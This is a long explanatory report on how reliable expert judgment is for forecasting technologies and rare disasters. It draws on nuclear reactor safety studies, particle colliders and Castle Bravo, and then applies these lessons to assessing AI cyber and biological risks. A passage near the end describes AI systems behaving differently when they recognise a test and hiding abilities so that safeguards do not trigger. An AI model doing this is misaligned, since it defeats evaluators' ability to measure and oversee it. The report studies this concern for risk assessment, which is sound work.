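Tournament organisers have gone beyond simply averaging forecasts. The Good Judgment Project won a forecasting competition run by an American intelligence research agency so decisively that the agency dropped the other teams. According to Collins's *Better forecasting*, the project gave extra weight to its best forecasters and used an algorithm to "extremise" the combined forecast, or move it closer to 0% or 100%.

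Extremising makes sense when forecasters hold different pieces of evidence. If several people each say 70% for separate reasons, someone who knew all their reasons would be more than 70% confident. A simple method is to square the odds, which turns 7 to 3 into 49 to 9, or about 84%. But if everyone has read the same papers, their agreement adds little evidence, and extremising would make the forecast overconfident. This is a serious risk with unbuilt technologies, since a small group of specialists may all rely on the same few prototypes.

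Paal concludes in *Two directions for research on forecasting* that organisations can reliably improve forecasts on a range of questions with methods proven in tournaments, but that few use them for practical decisions. The tournament questions were mostly about political and economic events over short periods, so the results are better evidence about forecasts of next year's elections than about forecasts of a reactor's cost in 2045.

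### Changing the question

The wording of a question can matter more than how an analyst combines the answers. In 2023, two ways of asking AI researchers about human-level performance produced forecasts 17 years apart. No method of weighting the respondents would have removed that gap, because the wording affected their answers. Organisers can detect such problems by giving each randomly chosen half of a panel a different version of the question. If the answers differ greatly, the decision-maker should treat the gap as part of the uncertainty.

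It is sometimes better to ask experts to rate a technology's components, and project its costs from those ratings, than to ask them for the costs directly. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* reports that when researchers checked this method against the known costs of solar power, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the projected ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83–100%.

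### AI forecasters

AI systems could make many of these methods less work. An analyst can ask an AI system the same question in a hundred wordings, or have it argue for and against a forecast, without tiring a panel of specialists.

In July 2026, AI systems matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test of predictions about future events. This is good evidence that AI can forecast well on the kinds of question in the test. But a test can score only questions that have been resolved, so a recent result mostly reflects short-range forecasts. Metaculus' contests between AI and human forecasters have the same limitation.

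Researchers can't easily solve this problem by asking AI systems to make forecasts about past technologies. Suppose they ask a system to predict the 2019 cost of solar power from the evidence available in 2010. The actual cost was probably in its training data, so the system could answer accurately without being good at forecasting.

Forecasts that depend on a decision nobody has made yet, such as how much a government will spend on research, are also no easier to check when an AI system makes them.

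## Can experts estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened?

Experts can often work out how a disaster might start, but their estimates of its probability are much less reliable, especially when the probability is tiny. An estimate of one in a billion is right only if the reasoning behind it contains no serious mistake, and serious mistakes are far more common than one in a billion. The best test comes from nuclear power, where analysts in 1975 calculated the chance of a core meltdown before any large American plant of the kind they studied had suffered one. Several reactor cores have melted since.

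### Why tiny probabilities are hard to check

If one expert puts the yearly chance of a disaster at one in a million and another puts it at one in 1,000, both will have almost perfect Brier scores after a year without the disaster. A century without the disaster is only about 1.1 times as likely if the first expert is right as it is if the second is right. A disaster in any one year would favour the second expert by 1,000 to one, so nearly all the useful evidence would come from the disaster itself.

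Under the 3/*n* rule applied earlier to the Space Shuttle, supporting an estimate of one in a billion per year would take about 3 billion years without a disaster. Researchers can gather evidence faster by observing hundreds of similar systems at once, as they do with reactors, but they cannot do this for the risk of igniting the atmosphere because there is only one. They also cannot yet use experts' accuracy on ordinary questions to decide whom to trust about catastrophic risks, since the 2022 forecasting tournament found no link between short-run accuracy and beliefs about those risks.

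### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a safety report gives the probability of disaster only on the assumption that its own argument is sound. The full probability is:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

Here X is the disaster, A means that the argument is sound, and the vertical bar means "given that". Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one in 1,000 chance that the report's argument is flawed and, if it is, a one in 1,000 chance of disaster. The first term is still about one in a billion, but the second is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

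The same reasoning applies to claims that a disaster is impossible, because a flaw in the argument would leave some risk. In *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, Raju (2014) quotes a former head of India's Atomic Energy Commission who put the chance of a nuclear accident in India at "1-in-infinity".

A flaw could also mean that the true risk is lower than reported. Ord and colleagues reply that an estimate close to zero has far more room to rise than to fall. For a reported risk of 10%, the correction would hardly matter.

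### Where the other two numbers come from

Ord and colleagues start with retractions of scientific papers to estimate how often arguments are flawed. Journals in a large medical database had retracted about 0.006% of their papers, but according to a statistical model, the rate would be 0.1% to 1% if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true rate of serious flaws is probably higher, but a major safety report is usually checked more than an ordinary medical paper. One in 1,000 is therefore a reasonable guess at the rate for careful reports, though that rate has not been measured.

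They also suggest judging an argument's theory, model and calculations separately. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was wrong because of its theory, since nobody then knew that radioactive decay produces heat. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because of a calculation error, when one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric units.

The chance of disaster if the argument is flawed is much harder to estimate, and the overall risk estimate depends heavily on it. In the table, the reported risk is always one in a billion and the chance of a flaw is always one in 1,000.

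| Chance of disaster if the argument is flawed | Total chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |

The formula gives good reason to doubt a tiny probability, but it doesn't provide a reliable replacement. To estimate the missing number, an expert has to set the argument aside and use other evidence. If an engineer's stress calculation for an ordinary bridge contains a mistake, the bridge will probably stand anyway, because designers add safety margins and most bridges stand. An expert judging an experiment that nobody has tried has no such record to consult.

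### Does the formula condemn every safe activity?

Ord and colleagues argue that the formula does not forbid dropping a pencil, even though nobody can prove that doing so will not destroy the world. They reason that no plausible mechanism connects the pencil to a disaster, so *not* dropping it is just as likely to cause one, and the two risks cancel out. This argument works for pencils but is less helpful for a new experiment, because someone must still judge whether a proposed mechanism is plausible. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) discusses a similar worry, known as Pascal's mugging, that if tiny probabilities matter, a claim of a large enough disaster could justify banning almost anything. The worry has less force when the claimed probability is not tiny.

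Some very small probabilities are trustworthy. Lottery organisers can calculate odds of one in many millions because they understand the draw completely and can test the equipment.

A second, independent safety argument also helps. If each argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. If the chance of disaster in that case is one in 1,000, the added risk is only one in a billion. The benefit is much smaller if both arguments depend on the same assumption.

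### Particle colliders

Ord and colleagues applied their formula to particle colliders, which smash particles together at nearly the speed of light. Critics feared that a collision might create a black hole or a "strangelet", a hypothetical clump of matter that could convert the Earth into more of itself. The main argument for safety was that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions throughout the universe for billions of years without destroying the Moon or stars.

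One influential analysis of a collider at Brookhaven in New York used evidence from cosmic rays to put the risk from strangelets below two in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3%, far larger than the reported risk.

Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in the safety case after the collider had been running for five years. People can exist only on planets that have survived, so they would see no planet-destroying disasters in their own past even if such disasters were common. The Earth's survival is therefore weak evidence of safety. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and still put the risk below one in a trillion per year. This supports the claim that experts can miss a flaw in an important safety argument, but it also shows that a flawed argument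 can have a correct conclusion.

Physicists assessing the safety of the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva argued that any black holes it made would evaporate at once. They added that if this was wrong, stable black holes made by cosmic rays should already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see, unless the black holes grew too slowly to threaten the Earth. The two arguments together are stronger than a single long calculation because they do not rely entirely on the theory that black holes evaporate.

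*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that one of these physicists, Michelangelo Mangano, spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. That figure assumes the theory is right. It is too low to be an estimate of the total risk, because nobody can be that sure of having made no mistake.

Ord and colleagues calculated how low the risk would have to be to justify switching on the collider. Suppose society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths. With 6.5 billion people at risk, the chance of disaster would have to be below about one in 6.5 million. If the safety argument had a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They considered that too low to assume without further argument. The collider has since run for years without a disaster, but this does little to settle the dispute, because someone who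 put the risk at one in a million would have expected the same result.

### Igniting the atmosphere

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might heat the air enough to start a runaway fusion reaction in its nitrogen. Hans Bethe and others calculated that this would not happen. Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the argument in a report in 1946, a year after the first test. They made pessimistic assumptions about how readily nitrogen would fuse and found that the hot air would still lose energy faster than fusion could supply it. But they recommended more work, because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

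Later nuclear bombs were thousands of times more powerful than the first, and none ignited the atmosphere. The calculations were right that the first bomb wouldn't do so, but we can't tell from one success how often such calculations are wrong.

### Castle Bravo

Scientists at the same laboratory, Los Alamos, seriously underestimated the yield of another bomb. They expected the Castle Bravo test of 1 March 1954 to yield 6 to 7 megatons, but it yielded 15, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and contaminated islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died.

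Ord and colleagues use the test as an example of a faulty model and give the usual explanation, that the designers overlooked reactions in lithium-7, a form of lithium that made up part of the fuel. *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project* (Bates and Chadwick, 2024) shows that this explanation is false. Scientists knew little about lithium-7 in early 1954, and their estimate of how readily it produces tritium, a fusion fuel, rose more than sixfold by July. But when Los Alamos simulated the bomb with modern computer codes, lithium-7 contributed little to the yield. A separate check at Livermore, the other main American weapons laboratory, gave similar results.

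Bates and Chadwick suspect the calculations had other faults, perhaps in their description of materials under extreme pressure, but say the real cause may never be fully known. Castle Bravo is still a clear case of experts misjudging a dangerous test. Experts can also learn the wrong lesson from a failure, as specialists did here when they repeated the wrong explanation for decades.

The designers of Castle Bravo needed an accurate estimate of the yield, so an error of a factor of two mattered. But physicists could rule out igniting the atmosphere just by showing that energy losses would exceed gains under pessimistic assumptions. Experts can often establish a limit like this even when they can't calculate an exact value.

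### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to move genes between species, a technique known as recombinant DNA. Some feared that bacteria carrying genes from tumour viruses might escape and infect people. In 1974 leading researchers called for a pause in certain experiments, and in 1975 a conference at Asilomar, California, agreed on precautions. The US National Institutes of Health issued strict rules in 1976 and began relaxing them within a few years, as many of the scientists came to think they had overstated the danger.

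Biologists could investigate this risk in small steps. In the late 1970s researchers put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into weakened laboratory bacteria and found it far less infectious than the virus itself. Laboratories also ran huge numbers of experiments without an epidemic. This is good evidence about the risk of routine work under the precautions then in force, but not about the risk of every organism someone might design.

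### The Reactor Safety Study

Early estimates of the risk of a nuclear accident were largely guesses. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes a 1957 poll of experts that put the chance of a major accident at about one in a million per reactor per year. Estimates from the mid-1960s ranged from one in 500 to one in 10 quadrillion. General Electric later put the chance that a reactor would fail to shut down after a routine disturbance at less than one in 400 trillion, while other experts put it between one in 100 and one in 10,000.

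The first thorough attempt was the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400, 1975). Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology led about 60 people, who worked on it for three years. They used two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with a fault, such as a broken pipe, and follows what happens as each safety system works or fails. A fault tree starts with a failed system and works backwards to the broken parts and human errors that could have caused it. Analysts then combine the probabilities.

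Suppose a pipe breaks once in 100 years, and the core melts only if two backup pumps then fail. If each pump independently fails one time in 100, the chance of a meltdown is 1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100, or one in a million per year. But suppose that in one of every 1,000 pipe breaks, a flood disables both pumps. The chance becomes 1/100 × (1/10,000 + 1/1,000), or about one in 91,000 per year, which is 11 times as high.

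The Fukushima plant in Japan had 13 backup generators. Raju calculates that if each had an independent 10% chance of failing in a given year, the chance of losing 12 of them would be about one in 100 billion. In 2011 one tsunami disabled 12 at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

Rasmussen's team put the chance of a core meltdown at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year, or one in 200 per year for the 100 reactors expected by 1980. They said their accident probabilities could be off by a factor of about five in either direction, which gives a range of one in 4,000 to one in 100,000 per reactor per year. The plants they studied had run for a combined total of only about 200 years. That record was compatible with a meltdown rate as high as one in 67 per reactor per year, so the estimate came almost entirely from the team's analysis rather than operating experience.

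### The Lewis review and Three Mile Island

A seven-member panel led by the physicist Harold Lewis reviewed the study for the commission. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978), the panel could not tell whether the meltdown figure was too high or too low, but was certain that the team had understated the figure's uncertainty. The study dealt poorly with common-cause failures, used some faulty statistics and lacked data on many components. It also underestimated operators' ability to improvise in an emergency, which would make the estimate too high. The panel thought any such total would always be open to doubt, because no set of trees can include every possible accident.

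In 1979 the commission said it no longer considered the study's estimates of overall risk reliable. That March, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The previous September, the Lewis panel had counted about 300 reactor-years of experience with the largest reactors. Under the study's estimate of one meltdown per 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of a meltdown in that much operation was only about 1.5%.

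In *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents*, Minarick and Kukielka (1982) then estimated the risk from near misses. They searched 19,400 reports of faults at American reactors from 1969 to 1979 and found 169 that could have been steps towards severe core damage. For each, they estimated the chance that the rest of the accident would have followed. Ten faults that each had a 1% chance of leading to core damage, for example, would count as a tenth of an accident.

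The estimate was 1.7 to 4.5 accidents per 1,000 reactor-years, 34 to 90 times the 1975 figure. But Three Mile Island contributed about half of that, and according to the report's preface, the estimate could be 10 or 100 times too high. In *Board Notification*, a memo to licensing officials, Purple (1982) added that changes the commission had already required should remove about 85% of the risk.

### How many meltdowns have there been?

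Later accidents provide a more direct test, but analysts disagree about which to count. *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018) counts five meltdowns in about 15,000 reactor-years: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl in 1986 and three reactors at Fukushima. Raju adds three partial meltdowns in France and East Germany. If the 1975 figure were right, there would be an average of 0.75 meltdowns in that many reactor-years. The table compares this with each count.

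| Accidents counted | Number | Observed rate per reactor-year | Chance of at least that many at 1 in 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raju's list | 8 | 1 in 1,900 | Under 0.001% |
| Wheatley and colleagues' list | 5 | 1 in 3,000 | 0.1% |
| The same, with Fukushima as one accident | 3 | 1 in 5,000 | 4% |
| The same, also without Chernobyl | 2 | 1 in 7,500 | 17% |

Raju counts Fukushima as three meltdowns because all three reactors contribute to the total years of operation. That is right for an average rate per reactor, but the last column is calculated as if meltdowns were independent. One tsunami caused all three, so counting them as one is fairer in that column. The argument for leaving out Chernobyl is that Western plants do not use its design. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies* notes that people in other countries commonly respond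 to an accident by saying "we don't build our reactors that way". Someone can say this after almost any accident, so it is a weak reason to exclude Chernobyl from a worldwide average, though it is a better reason when judging a study of American reactors.

Other accident totals vary even more. *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors*, from the World Nuclear Association, an industry group, counts three significant accidents in over 18,500 reactor-years. Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?* counts ten core meltdowns in about 19,000 reactor-years, but it includes experimental reactors.

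Based on the counts in the table, the worldwide rate was about three to ten times the 1975 figure. That is a substantial error, but the old judgment of one in a million was too low by a factor of more than 100. The comparison is also a little unfair because Rasmussen's team studied only American water-cooled plants.

Makers of newer reactors have calculated much lower risks. Westinghouse gives about one in 2 million per year for its AP1000, and Areva about one in 1.4 million for its EPR. Raju argues that past accidents almost certainly rule out such figures, even if safety has improved greatly over time. The accidents are good evidence that analysts can badly underestimate risk, but they happened at older reactors, so they don't directly measure the failure rate of a new design.

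Near misses since Three Mile Island are more reassuring. Wheatley and colleagues estimate that the risk at American reactors fell about a hundredfold after that accident, which supports current calculations that put it below one in 10,000 per year. However, the regulator's models had left out 30% of the significant near misses between 2000 and 2010, and such estimates may not fully capture rare events like an extreme tsunami.

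### What fault trees do well

Fault trees are more useful for finding weak points than for calculating the total risk. In the example with two pumps, protecting them from the flood would cut the risk by 91%, while making the pumps themselves perfectly reliable would cut it by 9%. If pipes break ten times as often as the analyst assumed, the estimated total risk is ten times too low, but flood protection is still the better choice.

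The 1975 study succeeded in identifying major sources of reactor risk. Regulators had concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe, but Rasmussen's team found that small leaks, routine disturbances and human error contributed more. The Lewis panel complained in 1978 that the commission's priorities did not reflect this finding. At Three Mile Island the next year, a routine disturbance was followed by a small loss of coolant through a stuck valve, and operators made it worse by misreading the situation. The study had also identified a problem with certain valves as the largest cause of meltdown risk in one type of reactor, and engineers had dealt with it by the time of the panel's review.

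The study's estimates for individual parts also held up better than its total. Engineers can test a part such as a pump thousands of times, which they can't do with a meltdown. Minarick and Kukielka found that many of the failure rates they calculated from operating records were within a factor of ten of those used in 1975.

A ranking can still be wrong if an important cause is missing from the trees. In a later study of five plants, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission included failures of the seals on coolant pumps, which analysts had understood less well in 1975. It also advised caution about any calculated meltdown risk below one in 100,000 per year, because the analysis might have left out some events.

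## How should expert judgment be used to assess the risks of future AI systems?

People assessing future AI systems have even less operating experience to draw on than reactor analysts had in 1975, so they rely heavily on expert judgment. The record from other technologies suggests using that judgment mainly for narrow questions whose answers can be checked later. It gives much less reason to trust experts' estimates of the overall probability of a catastrophe.

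### Where assessments rest on judgment today

The leading AI companies have published safety frameworks, which mostly consist of if-then commitments. Each company promises to apply specific safeguards if tests show that a model has reached a set level of a dangerous ability, such as helping with cyberattacks. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) point out in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* that this approach never measures the risk itself, so a company can't tell how far its safeguards reduce the risk or whether they are enough. Experts still have to decide which abilities are dangerous and how much of each is too much, and those decisions depend on beliefs about probability that the capability thresholds don't show.

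Developers of the most advanced models who sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI are supposed to model and estimate the risks to society. But *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Code calls for "state of the art" methods without defining them, and that specialists do not agree on what they are.

Researchers at SaferAI, which studies AI risk management, have tried to turn test scores into probabilities. In a pilot study, they asked cybersecurity specialists how likely a criminal group was to create and deploy working malware, one step in an attack on a large company (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*). They told the specialists that the chance was 25% without AI, and showed them five tasks from the Cybench security benchmark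 that had taken the fastest human teams between 7 minutes and five and a half hours. For each task, the specialists estimated the group's chance of success with help from an AI model that could reliably solve that task but nothing harder. Their answers averaged 30–35% for the models of the time and 40–65% for a model that could solve the hardest tasks.

The specialists worked in two groups, and more Cybench scores would not settle their disagreement. One group thought that a model able to solve hard puzzles would greatly help criminals with limited skills. The other thought the puzzles were too tidy to reveal much about real malware, which involves many connected problems. The percentages are rough because only seven specialists finished, two of them had misread the question, and they had 15 minutes per task. The disagreement is more useful than the percentages because it shows what researchers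 need to measure next.

SaferAI later modelled nine types of cyberattack in full. Nine human experts gave estimates for one type, and AI systems simulating experts gave estimates for all nine. For the type both groups assessed, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average. But their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower, and the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions yet.

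### From a scenario to a number

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) estimated the chance that a lone attacker or very small group would cause an epidemic with an engineered virus. The model compares today's risk with the risk if AI enabled an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and could also help plan an attack. The table shows the calculation for those graduates, using Righetti's central estimates.

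| Step | Without this AI help | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Graduates worldwide | 20 million | 20 million |
| Share able to make such a virus in a laboratory | 1% | 11% |
| Share of those who would get past other obstacles | 33% | 33% |
| Number of capable people | 67,000 | 730,000 |
| Share of those who would try in a given year | 0.03 per million | 0.06 per million |
| Expected attempts per year | 0.002 | 0.044 |

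(Righetti's summary labels the 33% as the share who would be caught or stopped, but the totals fit better if it is the share who would not.)

Similar calculations for people with doctorates in laboratory biology and for 200 million others bring the total to about 0.009 attempts a year without the AI help and 0.069 with it. Righetti gives each attempt a 20% chance of starting an epidemic, so the yearly risk is 0.17% without the help and 1.4% with it. The published figures are lower, at 0.15% and 1.0%, because they come from simulations that vary every input. The central estimate is that an epidemic would kill about 2.5 million people. With the AI help, expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year.

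A laboratory study could check whether AI raises the share of graduates who are capable from 1% to 11%. But the risk model also doubles the share of capable people without biology doctorates who would try, and no test of an AI model can check that because it can't measure people's intentions. Without the doubling, the central estimates give a risk of 0.8% instead of 1.4%.

Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the analysis and gave similar medians, 0.1% and 0.6%. Their agreement is weaker support than it appears, because they were responding to Righetti's work and may have anchored on it. Righetti's 90% range for the risk with AI help is 0.15% to 13%. Righetti concludes that such a model would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm, $100 billion in damage. However, the central estimate of the added harm is about $100 billion, so much of the range falls below that threshold.

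### Experts on AI and biological risk

*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), from the Forecasting Research Institute, is the largest study of expert opinion on this danger. It surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled general forecasters about the risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic, accidental or deliberate, that kills more than 100,000 people.

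The institute's summary, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, gives the median expert's answers under several conditions.

| Condition | Risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and checks on buyers of synthetic DNA | 0.4% |

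Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but the institute and the research group SecureBio ran the comparison and found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025.

The experts would not necessarily put the risk at 1.5% now, because they gave that figure for an event that most of them thought was years away. Its early arrival could mean that AI is more dangerous than they believed, or that the test is a weaker sign of danger than they believed. The table gives some reason to suspect the second. AI that enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza would be a much more direct threat than AI with a high test score, yet the experts estimated a slightly lower risk for it. The difference may be noise, but the estimate for making influenza should have been clearly higher.

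### The novice trial

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps beginners do the laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience had 39 four-hour sessions to complete tasks that model the making of a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading AI models, without the models' usual safety filters, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Neither group had an instructor.

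Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus of a kind used in gene therapy. The difference could easily be due to chance. The models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

AI may still have helped people in the trial. Those with AI had higher success rates on four of the five tasks and were ahead at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. So few people finished the core tasks that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. AI has also improved greatly since mid-2025.

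For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the trial's results before they were known. The table compares their median forecasts with the rates the trial's designers assumed when choosing its size.

| | Success with internet only | Success with AI as well |
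|---|---|---|
| Trial designers' assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' forecasts were the furthest from the results, but the groups were small, so chance could explain the differences between them. The virologists' main mistake was greatly overestimating how many beginners could do the work at all, perhaps because they had come to find it easy themselves. But their medians imply that AI would make success 1.3 times as likely, which is close to the trial's pooled estimate, while the superforecasters' medians imply a doubling.

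After learning the results, the forecasters lowered their median estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 only from 0.3% to 0.2%. That seems a reasonable response to one small trial of models that developers would soon replace.

### Errors about capability and errors about harm

AI passed a virology test sooner than experts predicted, but it helped beginners in a laboratory trial less than they predicted. Someone who raised every forecast because experts tend to underestimate AI would have made the forecasts for the trial less accurate.

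For an AI model's high test score to lead to a disaster, the model has to be useful to a real person, that person has to attempt an attack, and the attack has to succeed despite whatever defences exist. Test scores are available within days of a model's release, but evidence about usefulness takes months to arrive, and evidence about attacks is scarce. Experts can therefore learn from their mistakes about capability much faster than from their mistakes about harm.

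Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* notes that current biology evaluations also arguably miss the physical bottlenecks that make some people doubt the danger. The novice trial covered some of these bottlenecks, but gave participants a working laboratory and materials.

The trial is also poor evidence about trained biologists, who can recognise an AI model's mistakes and ask it better questions. In Righetti's model, people with doctorates in laboratory biology account for about two-thirds of the expected attempts before AI help. Neither the trial nor the virology test measured how much AI would help them.

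### Five rules from the record

Reactor analysts estimated the failure rates of parts better than the chance of a meltdown, so it makes sense to ask experts about each step in an AI risk before asking about the total risk. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) agree in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that narrow questions are easier to answer, but warn against dividing a risk too finely. The listed steps may miss some routes to harm, and experts who imagine different routes may give inconsistent answers. An assessor can check for these problems by comparing the experts' estimate of the total with the total implied by their answers about the steps, and investigating any large gap.

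The steps are also related, because the same general ability may help with all of them. As with the parts of a machine, treating the steps as independent can make success look too unlikely, but Jackson and colleagues report that most current models treat them this way. SaferAI partly avoids this mistake in its cyberattack models by estimating the chance of success at each step given the AI's test score and success at the previous step.

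**Assessors should widen experts' ranges to match their measured past error.** If a panel's 90% ranges have contained only 60% of true values, and would have contained 90% at twice the width, the assessor should double the width of its new ranges. This can work for forecasts of AI test scores, many of which can already be checked against results, but not yet for forecasts of harm. The novice trial provides only one error for harm, a forecast of 27% against a result of 5.2%, which is not enough to show how large errors usually are. Assessors should not apply the test-score correction to forecasts of harm, because the two kinds of forecast have erred in opposite directions.

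Recent trends have predicted AI test scores better than most expert panels have, so they are a sensible starting point for estimating when AI systems will reach a given capability. Experts who expect the pace to change should explain why. Trends in test scores stop being useful when scores approach the maximum, and they don't measure harm. To track how much practical help AI systems give, researchers would need to repeat the novice trial with newer models.

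**Safeguards should be tied to observed triggers instead of dates.** Experts expected AI to match virologists in 2030, so a government that had planned its biological safeguards for that year would have been about five years late. A rule that took effect when a model passed the test would not have depended on the forecast. Company frameworks already work this way, and this is probably their best feature.

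A trigger should be set well below the level that experts consider dangerous, to leave time to act. If a dangerous ability doubled every 129 days, as METR's time horizon recently has, and a safeguard took six months to build, the ability would grow about 2.7-fold before the safeguard was ready.

The choice of test matters too. A written test is quick but may suggest a danger when AI gives little practical help. A laboratory trial is more realistic, but the results of the 2025 trial came out six months after it ended. A trial of that size would also miss an increase of 10 percentage points, like the one in Righetti's scenario, at least a quarter of the time, even though such an increase would nearly triple the odds of success. A company could use the written test to decide when to take temporary precautions and a larger trial to decide whether to keep them.

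**Experts should record forecasts in a form that can be scored.** Murray and colleagues note that a prediction that AI will "significantly" increase damage is much harder to prove wrong than a prediction of a tenfold increase. Parry and colleagues give good examples of forecasts that can be scored. After seeing the trial's results, their median forecaster expected 7% of beginners with AI to succeed if researchers repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% if they did so in 2030.

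Rare catastrophes provide almost nothing to score, so for those it is more useful to score forecasts of the earlier steps.

### Where the comparison with reactors and rockets fails

All five rules come from technologies with a fairly definite purpose. Reactor analysts could list the main ways a core might overheat, though they missed some. Jackson and colleagues argue that this approach suits AI poorly because general-purpose systems work in open-ended settings. The same model can answer homework questions, write malware or run a company's accounts, and users can connect it to tools its developer never tested. An assessor can still break a specific danger into components, but has less reason to believe that the total covers every danger.

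Attackers and defenders also adapt. If criminals start using AI to find weaknesses in software, companies may use AI to fix those weaknesses, so an estimate based on today's defences may soon be out of date. AI models also change much faster than the Shuttle, which NASA flew in much the same form for 30 years. Two new models came out during the eight weeks of the novice trial.

Some AI failures are also hard to notice. A rocket explosion is obvious, but an AI model can give a wrong answer that looks right, and reports of cyberattacks often don't record whether the attacker used AI. A record with no known failures is therefore weaker evidence of safety. By the 3/*n* rule, 300 uses without a failure support a failure rate below 1%. If people notice only one failure in ten, 300 uses without a noticed failure support only a rate below 10%.

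The most serious difference is that an AI system, unlike a pump, may behave differently when it recognises a test. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop listed this "evaluation awareness" among their concerns about benchmark results. If a system does behave differently, running more tests of the same kind will make assessors more confident without making them more accurate. Experts then have little past experience to help them judge how likely good behaviour in tests is to continue in use. A system that hides an ability would also not trigger safeguards that depend on detecting that ability.

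### Are such probabilities too unreliable for policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not base decisions on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. Nothing similar has happened before, so past cases can't provide the probability, and neither can theory. Scientists can estimate the risk from large asteroids by combining physics with records of thousands of small impacts, but nobody has an equivalent theory of how AI will develop and how people will govern it.

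The remaining basis for an estimate is personal judgment, which varies widely. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a government owes the people burdened by its restrictions an explanation that a guess cannot provide.

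They also argue that track records can't show whom to trust about rare events. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who is equally good but never goes below 1%. If the two forecast different events, they calculate, telling them apart by Brier score would take about a trillion forecasts. If the two forecast the same events, a rough calculation suggests that about 100,000 would be enough, of which only about 1,000 would concern events with a true probability below 1%. Even a forecaster who passed this test would have shown skill at predicting rare events in general, not extinction from AI.

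titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, makes a related point about data. Even if researchers could extend a trend in deaths caused by AI, it would describe current systems, not the future ones that people fear.

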